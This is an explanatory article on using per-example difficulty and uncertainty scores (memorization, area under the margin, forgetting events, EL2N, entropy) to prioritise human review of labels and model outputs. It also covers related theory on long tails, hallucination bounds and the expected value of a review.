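# Using per-example difficulty scores to direct human review

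## What difficulty scores measure and how a review budget uses them

A difficulty score measures how hard an example is for a given machine-learning model. An example is an item of data, such as a photograph, a sentence or a contract clause, usually with a label that records the right answer. Researchers built several of these scores to find training data they could discard. Reviewers also use them in quality control to find the examples most worth checking, on the assumption that harder examples are more likely to be wrong.

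Checking labels by hand is slow. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained each label and, at least a month later, judged one another's explanations. Each person spent about 26 hours labelling and 15 judging, so the 500 items took some 164 hours of trained work. At that pace, even a small dataset of 10,000 items would take about 3,300 hours. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, call the size of modern datasets one of the biggest bottlenecks for human auditing. Medicine has the same problem with higher stakes. Raya-Povedano (2023), in *AI in breast cancer screening*, describes a very heavy load of mammograms, most of them normal, and too few expert radiologists to read them. The review budget is the number of items that people can check. A difficulty score is useful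 if reviewers who use it to choose those items find more problems than they would by choosing at random.

### Wrong outputs, wrong labels and contested labels

"Finding errors" can mean three different jobs, and a score that suits one of them may be useless for another.

One job of human review is to catch wrong model outputs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report any misuse of the Trademarks. Under the definition, that duty does not cover a lookalike name missing from the exhibit, but a language model that had not seen the definition got this wrong. A reviewer who catches the error can correct it before anyone acts on it, but has to find it without a recorded right answer to check against.

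Finding mislabelled examples is a different task, because the recorded answer itself is wrong. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense. In the example, Jason, unlike Joel, got into deep financial trouble because one of them managed a fortune poorly. The recorded answer is Joel, so a model that correctly answers "Jason" is marked wrong.

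A label is contested when competent people disagree on it and no single answer is clearly right. In one WinoGrande item, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, because one of them has to be at work at 10 am. The dataset gives Aaron as the answer, but Swayamdipta and colleagues judge Samuel equally plausible. Changing the label to Samuel would not fix the item, so a reviewer can only note that both answers are plausible or rewrite the sentence. This item and the one about Jason both fall in the dataset's "hard-to-learn" region, so the score alone does not distinguish them.

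Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the line between error and disagreement by asking the annotators themselves. They count a label as an error only if, on second reading, its own authors reject every explanation they gave for it. Any other label stands, even beside a label that contradicts it. After they removed the errors in this sense, their 500 items still carried 1.5 labels each on average. (They had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so that figure is no guide to ordinary data.)

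### Scores that need the recorded label

Most difficulty scores come from training a model. A classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed set, gives each label a probability. Training goes through the data many times, and each full pass is an epoch. Each training step adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the recorded label shrinks. An example's training dynamics are the changes in the model's loss, confidence or correctness on that example over the epochs. In the formulas, $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its recorded label, which may be wrong.

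The memorization score is the most expensive of the family and the one with the clearest meaning. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write it, for a training method $A$, a training set $S$ and example $i$, as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big)-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

where $h$ is a trained model and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. It is how much more often the model gets the example's label right when the training set includes that example than when it does not. An ordinary photograph of a golden retriever scores near zero, because the other dogs already teach the model what to answer. If models get a photograph right 95% of the time with it in training and 15% of the time without it, the score is 0.80. That photograph could show an uncommon breed of dog, or it could show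 a bird that somebody labelled "dog"; Feldman's account of why models memorize at all turns on the difficulty of telling such cases apart.

Computing the formula directly would require removing each example in turn and retraining many times. Feldman and Zhang estimate that this would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples and a standard deviation below 0.1. They instead draw random subsets, each holding 70% of the data, and train one model on each. For every example, they compare the models trained with it to those trained without it, so the same models serve the whole dataset. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so about 1,400 models saw any given image and 600 did not. For the smaller collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), they trained 4,000. Strictly, the scores describe memorization in a training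 set 70% of the real size. Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the last layer of the network, which takes far less computation, but this failed completely to detect memorized examples.

The memorization score is defined only for training examples, because it compares how often models predict an example's recorded label when trained with and without that example. An input to a deployed model was never in the training set and has no recorded label.

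Few people can afford thousands of training runs, so most of the other scores are things one can log during a single run. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, add up an example's loss over training, relying on earlier work that shows this sum to bound the memorization score. Divided by the number of epochs $T$, it becomes the average loss:

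$$\bar{\ell}_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(y_i,f_t(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the model after epoch $t$. An example that the model learns late, or never, keeps a high average. Swayamdipta and colleagues average the probability on the recorded label instead, and call the result confidence:

$$\hat{\mu}_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Low confidence means a hard example. They add two more measures: variability, the standard deviation of the same probability over the epochs, and correctness, the share of epochs in which the model's own answer matches the record. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists essentially the same measure as correctness among the proxies for memorization that take little compute. Examples with low confidence and low variability are called "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are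 called "ambiguous". "Ambiguous" describes only the model's behavior, so the text of an ambiguous example can be clear to a reader. One such example contrasts Kayla, who dated many people at once, with Betty, and the blank calls for whichever of them was in an exclusive relationship. A reader can easily tell that the answer is Betty, but the recorded answer is Kayla, which is wrong.

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, built a score specifically for wrong labels. It uses logits, the raw numbers $z_k$ that a network computes for each label $k$ before it turns them into probabilities:

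$$\mathrm{AUM}(x_i,y_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z^{(t)}_{y_i}(x_i)-\max_{k\neq y_i}z^{(t)}_{k}(x_i)\Big)$$

The area under the margin is how far the network scores the recorded label above the highest-scoring alternative, averaged over training. A low or negative value suggests the label may be wrong. Suppose an image of a bird is labelled "dog". Updates from that image push the network towards "dog", but updates from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird" and have the stronger effect for most of training. The network eventually memorizes the wrong label, so Pleiss and colleagues stop training before the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step), while the margin still shows the conflict.

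The right cut-off depends on the data. With 40% of labels deliberately scrambled, margins ranged from about −4 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from −7 to 5 on CIFAR-100, where up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had negative margins. Zero is therefore a poor cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues set one by moving a random subset of the training data into a made-up extra class, so that every label in the subset is wrong. They then flag any other example whose margin is at or below the 99th percentile of the margins in that subset. This fixes the number of flagged examples, which may be more or fewer than the review budget covers.

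Forgetting events are cruder. Let $\mathrm{acc}_i^t$ be 1 if the model classifies example $i$ correctly at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count a forgetting event whenever

$$\mathrm{acc}_i^{t}>\mathrm{acc}_i^{t+1}$$

The score is the number of times the model gets an example right and then gets it wrong at the next check. Checks happen only when the example comes up in a training batch, so the score misses some of these changes. Examples that the model never learns go to the top of the list, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. Many examples tie. Across five training runs on MNIST, the network never forgot 91.7% of the images once it had learned them, so the score cannot rank those images against each other. These ties hardly matter to a reviewer who starts with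 the highest scores.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted scores after only a few epochs. Write $p_t(x_i)$ for the list of the model's probabilities and $\mathbf{y}_i$ for a list with 1 at the recorded label and 0 everywhere else. Their two scores are

$$\mathrm{EL2N}_i=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|p_t(x_i)-\mathbf{y}_i\big\|_2\qquad\qquad \mathrm{GraNd}_i=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,\ell\big(y_i,f_t(x_i)\big)\big\|_2$$

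The error norm, EL2N, is the distance between the model's probabilities and complete certainty in the recorded label. The gradient norm, GraNd, measures how much this one example would change the model's weights $w$ in a training step. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over separate training runs; Paul and colleagues used ten. An early version of their paper also reported that the gradient norm worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, found that it does not, and Paul and colleagues corrected the result, which a bug in a software library had caused.

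These scores depend heavily on the recorded label. Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The error norm is 0.37 if the recorded label is "cat" and 1.16 if it is "fox", even though the photograph and the model are the same.

The variance of gradients, from Agarwal and colleagues, is the exception in this group, because it can do without a recorded label. They take the logit for one label and compute its gradient with respect to each pixel, which is how much the logit would move if that pixel changed. They repeat this at $K$ checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. With $S_{t,n}$ for the gradient at pixel $n$ and checkpoint $t$, and $\mu_n$ for its mean over the checkpoints,

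$$\mathrm{VoG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big(S_{t,n}-\mu_n\big)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. (Despite the name, this is a standard deviation.) It measures how much the model's sensitivity to each part of the image keeps shifting, and they then compare the value with those of other images in the same class. The label in question can be the one the model predicts, so the score also works on new images, provided somebody kept the checkpoints; the last three were enough in their experiments. Which three matters a great deal. Over the last three epochs, high-scoring images had the highest error rates, and over the first three the order reversed.

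Although their formulas differ, these scores mostly agree. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of one network on CIFAR-10 and found that a single underlying factor accounts for most of the variation among the training-based scores. Random variation between training runs is a bigger concern than the choice of formula. When they averaged a score over two separate sets of five runs, the typical example's rank differed between the sets by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. In a list of 10,000, that is 300 to 1,000 places, enough to move an item into or out of a batch of 500 reviews.

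Difficulty is also not a fixed property of the item. Fazla and Hashemi worked with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the land or water background usually matches the kind of bird. An image's error norm changed markedly when they trained on the same data without backgrounds, and they argue that a common bird in an unusual place can score higher than a truly unusual bird.

### Scores that need no label

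Once a model is in use, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and every formula that contains $y_i$ is out of reach. What remains are uncertainty scores, which use only the model's output. The simplest subtracts the top probability from one. Entropy takes in the whole spread of probabilities. When a model returns only text, one can put the same question to it $m$ times and measure how far the answers disagree:

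$$u_{\text{top}}=1-\max_k p_k\qquad\quad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\qquad\quad u_{\text{dis}}=1-\frac{\text{count of the most common answer}}{m}$$

The top-probability score is high when even the model's most probable answer has a low probability. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many answers. Disagreement is high when the model gives different answers on repeated attempts, and the same formula works with one answer from each of $m$ different models. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the top-probability score is 0.30 and the entropy is 0.80 (in natural logarithms), whether the recorded label is "cat" or "fox". So uncertainty scores cannot reveal a wrong label unless someone also compares the model's answer with the recorded label.

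Wu and Xiao compared a score that needs the answer key with several that don't, using the same questions. The keyed score is one minus the probability that a small open model gives to the correct option. The key-free scores were disagreement among ten sampled answers, the entropy of those ten votes, the confidence that the tested model stated when asked, and the small model's top probability. The keyed score ranked errors far better, but as Wu and Xiao point out, it cannot flag live requests. It can help reviewers decide which questions in an existing test to check first. Wu and Xiao also show that disagreement misses errors a model makes consistently. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the tested models, got 229 of their synthetic questions wrong at the first attempt. On 93 of those, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples, so the disagreement score was zero.

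| Score | Needs a label? | Needs access to training? | Works on a new input to a deployed model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization score | Yes | Yes, thousands of runs | No, training examples only |
| Average loss, confidence | Yes | Yes, one run | No |
| Area under the margin | Yes | Yes, two partial runs | No |
| Forgetting events | Yes | Yes, one run | No |
| Error norm, gradient norm | Yes | Yes, the first epochs of several runs | No |
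| Variance of gradients | No, the predicted label will do | Yes, saved checkpoints | Yes, with the checkpoints |
| Small model's probability for the keyed answer | Yes | No | No |
| Top probability, entropy | No | No, but needs output probabilities | Yes |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | No | No | Yes, at the price of repeated queries |
| Disagreement between models | No | No, but needs several models | Yes |

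Annotation teams often mix the two approaches: a model predicts a label for each item, and a person reviews every item where the prediction differs from the human label. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), a study of a large industrial labelling programme, notes that this method misses items where the model and the annotator make the same mistake.

### Difficulty and risk

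A risk score estimates the chance that a case is of the kind someone is looking for. Like a difficulty score, it can be used to choose which cases people review, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, an AI system rated 122,969 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme on a scale of 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. One scenario treats examinations rated 1 to 5 as normal and has two radiologists read the rest.

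A rating of 10 in that scheme doesn't mean the system is likely to be wrong. An obvious tumour, for example, has high risk but low difficulty. A cancer that the system rates 1 is about the worst mistake it can make, yet that case appears at the bottom of the list. If a risk estimate $r$ is accurate and the system classifies a case as cancer whenever $r$ exceeds one half, the chance of a wrong classification is the smaller of $r$ and $1-r$, which is highest in the middle of the scale. Sorting by risk therefore helps a radiologist find cancers, but a reviewer looking for the system's mistakes would start with the borderline cases, and would still miss the cancers it confidently rated 1.

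### What a review budget buys

Suppose 500 items in a dataset of 10,000 are wrong, and staff have time to review 500. Reviewing 500 items at random would find about 25 errors, since one item in twenty is wrong. If 40% of the 500 items ranked highest by a difficulty score are wrong, reviewing those instead would find 200.

That 40% is the precision at budget, the share of reviewed items that are wrong. Recall at budget is the share of all errors that fall among the reviewed items. Here it is 200 out of 500, also 40%, but the two match only because the budget equals the number of errors. Lift is the number of errors found by following the score divided by the number found by reviewing as many items at random, which here is 200/25, or 8. A perfect score would reach a lift of 20. The other 300 errors remain among the 9,500 unreviewed items, an error rate of 3.2%, compared with 5% after random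 review. A lift of 8 therefore cuts the remaining error rate by a little over a third, which is less than readers might expect from the lift alone.

When studies report different measures, two identities help convert between them. Precision equals lift times the overall error rate, and recall equals lift times the share of items reviewed. Wu and Xiao used their keyed score to sort 6,529 questions about commercial contracts into five bins. They estimate that the top two bins hold 23% of the questions and 66% of the errors made by GPT-5.6-terra, a larger language model. Reviewing those two bins would therefore give a recall of 66%, a lift of about 2.9 and, with an overall error rate of 13.2%, a precision of roughly 38%. A reviewer would find an error in about two of every five checks, close to the rate in the invented case, but the lift is barely a third as large because errors were more common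 overall.

Many papers leave the budget out and report an area under a curve. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision as a reviewer works down the list until every error has turned up. Its chance level is the error rate itself, 0.05 in the example. The two can give very different impressions of one ranking, as the same 10,000 items show:

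| Order of the 10,000 items | Errors found in 500 reviews | Lift | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 200 errors in the top 500, the rest in random order | 200 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| All 500 errors spread evenly over the top 6,500 | 38 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The last two rankings have exactly the same AUROC, but one leads reviewers to five times as many errors. AUROC measures order across the whole list, including the thousands of places that no reviewer will reach. A rank correlation has the same weakness. For instance, *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports average correlations of about 0.39 to 0.43 between its score and the size of a model's errors on regression datasets. These correlations are evidence of a real relationship, but they don't show what the top 5% of the list contains.

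The gap between AUROC and AUPRC matters most when errors are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that the ROC plot can mislead readers when negatives far outnumber positives. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* provides an example, though its mammography model produces a risk score rather than a difficulty score. On 1,440 breasts, 62 of them with a malignancy, the model had an AUROC of 0.876 and an AUPRC of 0.318. Chance AUPRC there is about 0.04, so the model did well on both measures, but AUPRC gives a much better idea of how often a radiologist working down the list would find a malignancy.

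All of this arithmetic assumes that each review costs the same and settles the matter, and contested labels break that assumption. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* therefore sets its budget in labels. The aim is to maximise the share of items whose majority label is correct,

$$\max\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat{y}_i=y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{N}n_i\le B$$

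where $\hat{y}_i$ is the majority label for item $i$, $y_i$ is now the correct one, $n_i$ is the number of labels collected for the item and $B$ is the total that the project can afford. The priority score in that work takes account of an item's difficulty as well as how likely its label is to be wrong. A photograph of a cat filed under "truck" may need one more opinion. A blurred chest X-ray can use up five and still end in a split vote.

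## What theory says about rare examples, wrong labels and the value of a review

The memorization score comes from a theory of why models memorize. Modern networks typically fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorizing unusual examples can be the best strategy available, contrary to the usual view that a well-tuned model should not memorize them. The argument also explains why reviewers who follow the score find unusual but correct examples mixed in with the errors.

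### Why a good model memorizes some wrong labels

Photographs in a class such as "bird" fall into many subgroups, which differ by species, angle and surroundings. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Feldman assumes that a learning algorithm is not given the frequency of each subgroup, and that it cannot predict well on a subgroup until it has trained on at least one example from it.

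In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. The model can get such a singleton right only by memorizing its label, because nothing else in the data indicates what that label should be. Memorizing it lowers the error rate on new data by roughly $1/n$ if the subgroup's frequency in the world is around $1/n$, but helps very little if the subgroup is far rarer, because almost no new example will resemble the singleton.

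When a subgroup has only one example in the training data, that example is not enough to determine whether memorizing it will improve accuracy. In long-tailed data, the subgroups with frequencies near $1/n$ together make up a sizeable share of the data the model will be used on, so an algorithm that skips these singletons loses meaningful accuracy. To avoid that loss, it has to memorize the useless singletons along with the useful ones.

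Feldman puts a price on each singleton that an algorithm $A$ fails to fit:

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\ \ge\ \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{singletons that }A\text{ gets wrong}\big],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^{2}(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach, $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup seen exactly once. Feldman calculates $\tau_1$ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups under a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and each one left unfitted adds about $0.47/n$ to the error. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that doesn't fit the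 singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. If no subgroups have frequencies near $1/n$, memorizing singletons has almost no benefit, even when the dataset contains many of them.

The same reasoning applies when a singleton's label might be wrong but is still more likely to be right than any alternative. Fitting the label is still the best choice, and not fitting it raises the expected error by $\tau_1$ times the gap between the recorded label's probability of being right and the runner-up's. If those probabilities are 80% and 10%, the increase is 70% of what it would be for a certain label. An algorithm that fits singletons for this reason will also memorize the labels that turn out to be wrong. The argument does not cover a mislabelled example in a crowded subgroup, where the right label can be inferred from neighbouring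 examples and memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

This model of learning relies on strong simplifications, such as one correct label for each subgroup. Feldman and Zhang tested its predictions on real photographs. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. On CIFAR-100, they found memorized training images that each had a marked effect on a particular test image of the same class. Removing those training images lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images those training images had influenced, as the theory predicts if each memorized image mainly helps with its own small subgroup.

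*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorizing wrong labels may degrade a model when they make up a large share of the data. It also says it is unclear how far proofs that models need to memorize apply to more typical datasets.

### A rare example beside a mislabelled one

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a review list. Of the models trained with a correctly labelled photograph of an uncommon dog breed, 95% might predict its recorded label, compared with 5% of those trained without it. For a photograph of a bird labelled "dog", the figures might be 95% and 2%.

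$$\mathrm{mem}_{\text{rare}}=0.95-0.05=0.90\qquad\qquad\mathrm{mem}_{\text{mislabelled}}=0.95-0.02=0.93$$

A cut-off between 0.90 and 0.93 would separate this pair, but an even stranger dog could easily score 0.94 and fall on the wrong side. More training runs would make the scores more precise but wouldn't solve the problem, because both photographs are hard to predict from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang found the same mixture among images with scores close to 1, which were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

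Rare examples and wrong labels can both score high, which limits the precision a reviewer can expect. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, 200 of the 500 highest-scoring items had wrong labels. If the other 300 are rare examples with equally high scores, measuring memorization more accurately won't raise precision above 40%.

Similar examples, where they exist, can help to distinguish a wrong label from a rare example. A bird labelled "dog" conflicts with the labels of hundreds of similar birds, but if its species appears nowhere else in the dataset, there are no such labels to compare it with. Feldman remarks that in most benchmark datasets only relatively atypical examples are mislabelled. If so, many wrong labels are on examples where the data help least in recognising the error. A person who knows dogs can still recognise it, using knowledge that is not in the dataset. Human review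 is therefore a much better response to a high score than automatic deletion, which would also remove the rare examples that are most useful for training the model.

### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Rare examples and contested labels can both make a model uncertain, but for different reasons. With a rare example, the model lacks information that more examples of the same kind would supply, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty is called aleatoric when the input doesn't determine the answer, as with a contested label. More examples would then only improve the estimate of how often people choose each answer. Feldman's theory is about epistemic uncertainty, because it treats too little data on unusual cases, rather than noise in the labels, as the main obstacle to accuracy.

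A single probability cannot tell them apart. A model might give "cat" 50% because it has never seen such an animal, or because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell. Several separately trained models give a better clue. If $p_m$ is the list of probabilities from model $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $M$ models, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{uncertainty within each model}}+\underbrace{\Big(H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)\Big)}_{\text{disagreement between models}}$$

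Suppose every model gives "cat" and "fox" 50% each. The entropy of the average is 0.69, and all of it comes from the uncertainty within each model, which suggests an ambiguous picture. Now suppose half the models give "cat" 99% and the other half give "fox" 99%. The average and its entropy are the same, but 0.64 of the entropy now comes from disagreement between models, which suggests there was too little data to determine the answer. This split is only an estimate, because models trained on the same data can be affected by the same gap in it and confidently agree on a wrong answer, in which case both parts are small.

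The boundary also depends on what information people are willing to add. For example, a second X-ray might resolve the uncertainty left by a blurred one, but more training data will not.

| Reason for a high score | Would more examples help? | Useful response from a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare example with a correct label | Yes | Confirm the label, keep the item and look for more like it |
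| Mislabelled example | They may expose the error but will not correct the record | Replace the label |
| Contested label | No | Collect several opinions and keep the spread, or rewrite the item |

Ambiguous examples and mislabeled ones call for different responses, so some scores subtract an estimate of ambiguity from the evidence of a label error. Experiments with planted errors have tested this idea.

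### Facts seen once and false statements

Singletons also appear in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask how often a base model must state falsehoods. A base model has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training to make it helpful or truthful. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, for example, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

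The reasoning starts from an old estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample have turned up only once, then the chance that the next item will be entirely new is about 20%. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can only guess at a birthday that it has never seen. A model that imitates its training text faithfully will also state birthdays about as often as that text does, including birthdays it has no way of knowing. In the formal version, with a probability of at least 99%,

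$$\mathrm{err}+\delta\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if all the questions are about birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the training text with the share of the model's own output to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta=0$, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million training examples but only 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

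The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, which do, to make matters worse.
- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. Arithmetic and spelling follow rules, so the theorem does not apply to them.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The model is well calibrated, so that $\delta$ is small. That is typical of base models, but later training often changes it.

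The result does not prove that all language models must state falsehoods, since a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again limit the result to pretrained models. They contrast birthdays with capital cities, which models rarely get wrong because the training text mentions every capital many times.

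Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or the option of not answering, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that version on simple models that choose each item in a statement based on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples lowered the share of false statements by up to 40%. The repetition made the models overconfident about familiar facts; that is, it raised $\delta$.

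The theorem predicts that many statements about obscure people will be false, but it gives only an overall rate, so a reviewer can't use it to rank individual statements. The number of facts seen once in training indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The facts seen once are not themselves the likely errors, since the model may have memorized them.

Some statements missing from the training data are true. The 2023 proof assumes that all such statements are equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, because some untested scientific ideas are much more plausible than others. The researchers trained models on data with different shares of facts seen once and counted how often the models produced correct results that postdated their training. In both materials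 science and genomics, models trained on a larger share of these facts made more discoveries. In their theory, if each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model produces one discovery for every false statement among them. A reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar would therefore discard the discoveries along with the false statements.

### When a review is worth its cost

Once a reviewer can do harm as well as good, the chance of an error is not enough to decide where to look. Let $p$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $c$ the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is, and $L$ the harm that a correction avoids. Let $f$ be the chance that the reviewer overturns an output that was right, $D$ the harm of doing so and $k$ the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected harm is $pL$. With one, it is $p(1-c)L+(1-p)fD$, plus the cost $k$. The value of the review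 is the difference:

$$V=p\,c\,L-(1-p)\,f\,D-k$$

A review is worth doing when $V$ is positive. Suppose an error costs $100, whether the model or the reviewer makes it, a review costs $5, and the reviewer overturns 2% of correct outputs. If the reviewer corrects 90% of the errors, a review is worth doing when the chance of an error exceeds about 8%. If the reviewer corrects only 20%, the chance must exceed about 32%.

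The hardest items are not necessarily the best ones to review. Suppose two outputs have equal harms and costs, leaving aside for now the risk that a reviewer overturns a correct output. The harder one has a 50% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could fix only 20% of such errors. The easier one has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer could fix 90% of those errors.

$$\text{hard: }0.50\times0.20=0.10\qquad\qquad\text{easier: }0.20\times0.90=0.18$$

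A hundred reviews would correct 10 errors among the hard items and 18 among the easier ones. Ranking by a difficulty score, or by any estimate of $p$ alone, would put the hard items first. The gap narrows when reviewers overturn correct outputs, because more of the easier items are already right. But if introducing an error does as much harm as leaving one uncorrected, reviewing the hard items is better only when the reviewer overturns more than about 27% of correct outputs. Both $c$ and $f$ can change over a working day as reviewers tire.

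C. K. Chow's rejection rule, from early work on machines that read printed characters, is the special case of a reviewer who never errs. With $c=1$ and $f=0$, the formula reduces to

$$\text{pass the item to a person if}\quad p>\frac{k}{L}$$

When the review costs $5 and the error costs $100, the machine should answer alone only if its chance of being wrong is below 5%. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule of the same form for testing language models: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 9 points at $t=0.9$. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. They also found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose models by such scores favour models that guess, so a reviewer cannot rely on a model to withhold its doubtful answers.

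Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, apply the same idea to a fixed budget. Their classifier gives each item a probability $r$ of belonging to a class, accepts items with high values, rejects those with low values and sends the rest to a person. If the probabilities are accurate, the reviewer is perfect and all errors are equally bad, the value of a review is the chance that the classification is wrong, so the best policy is to check the items nearest 0.5. If a team instead wants the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the best cut-off without review is half that score. For a system with an F1 of 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, so the cases most worth checking are no longer centred on 0.5.

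Real reviewers make mistakes, and they make more on some items than on others. Learning to defer builds this into the training of the model. Instead of assigning a fixed cost to rejection, developers train a classifier together with a rule that predicts whether a particular person would do better on a given item. When the two kinds of harm are equal, the review-value formula expresses the same comparison:

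$$\frac{V}{L}=\underbrace{\big[p\,c+(1-p)(1-f)\big]}_{\text{chance of being right after review}}-\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{chance of being right before}}-\frac{k}{L}$$

Review raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 60% for the hard item above, and from 80% to 98% for the easier one. Estimating how likely reviewers are to be right is difficult because it takes records of their answers on similar items as well as the right answers. The optimization is also hard. Muric and Minton cite a proof that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

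### Ranking by review value instead of risk

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, put the argument to a direct test. They score each answer by

$$\mathrm{RV}_i=\frac{r_i\,c_i\,h_i}{q_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong (which they call risk), $c_i$ is how correctable it is, $h_i$ is the severity of the error and $q_i$ is the cost of the review. Dividing by the cost suits a fixed budget, since it ranks items by what each hour of review buys. The formula has no term for overturning correct answers.

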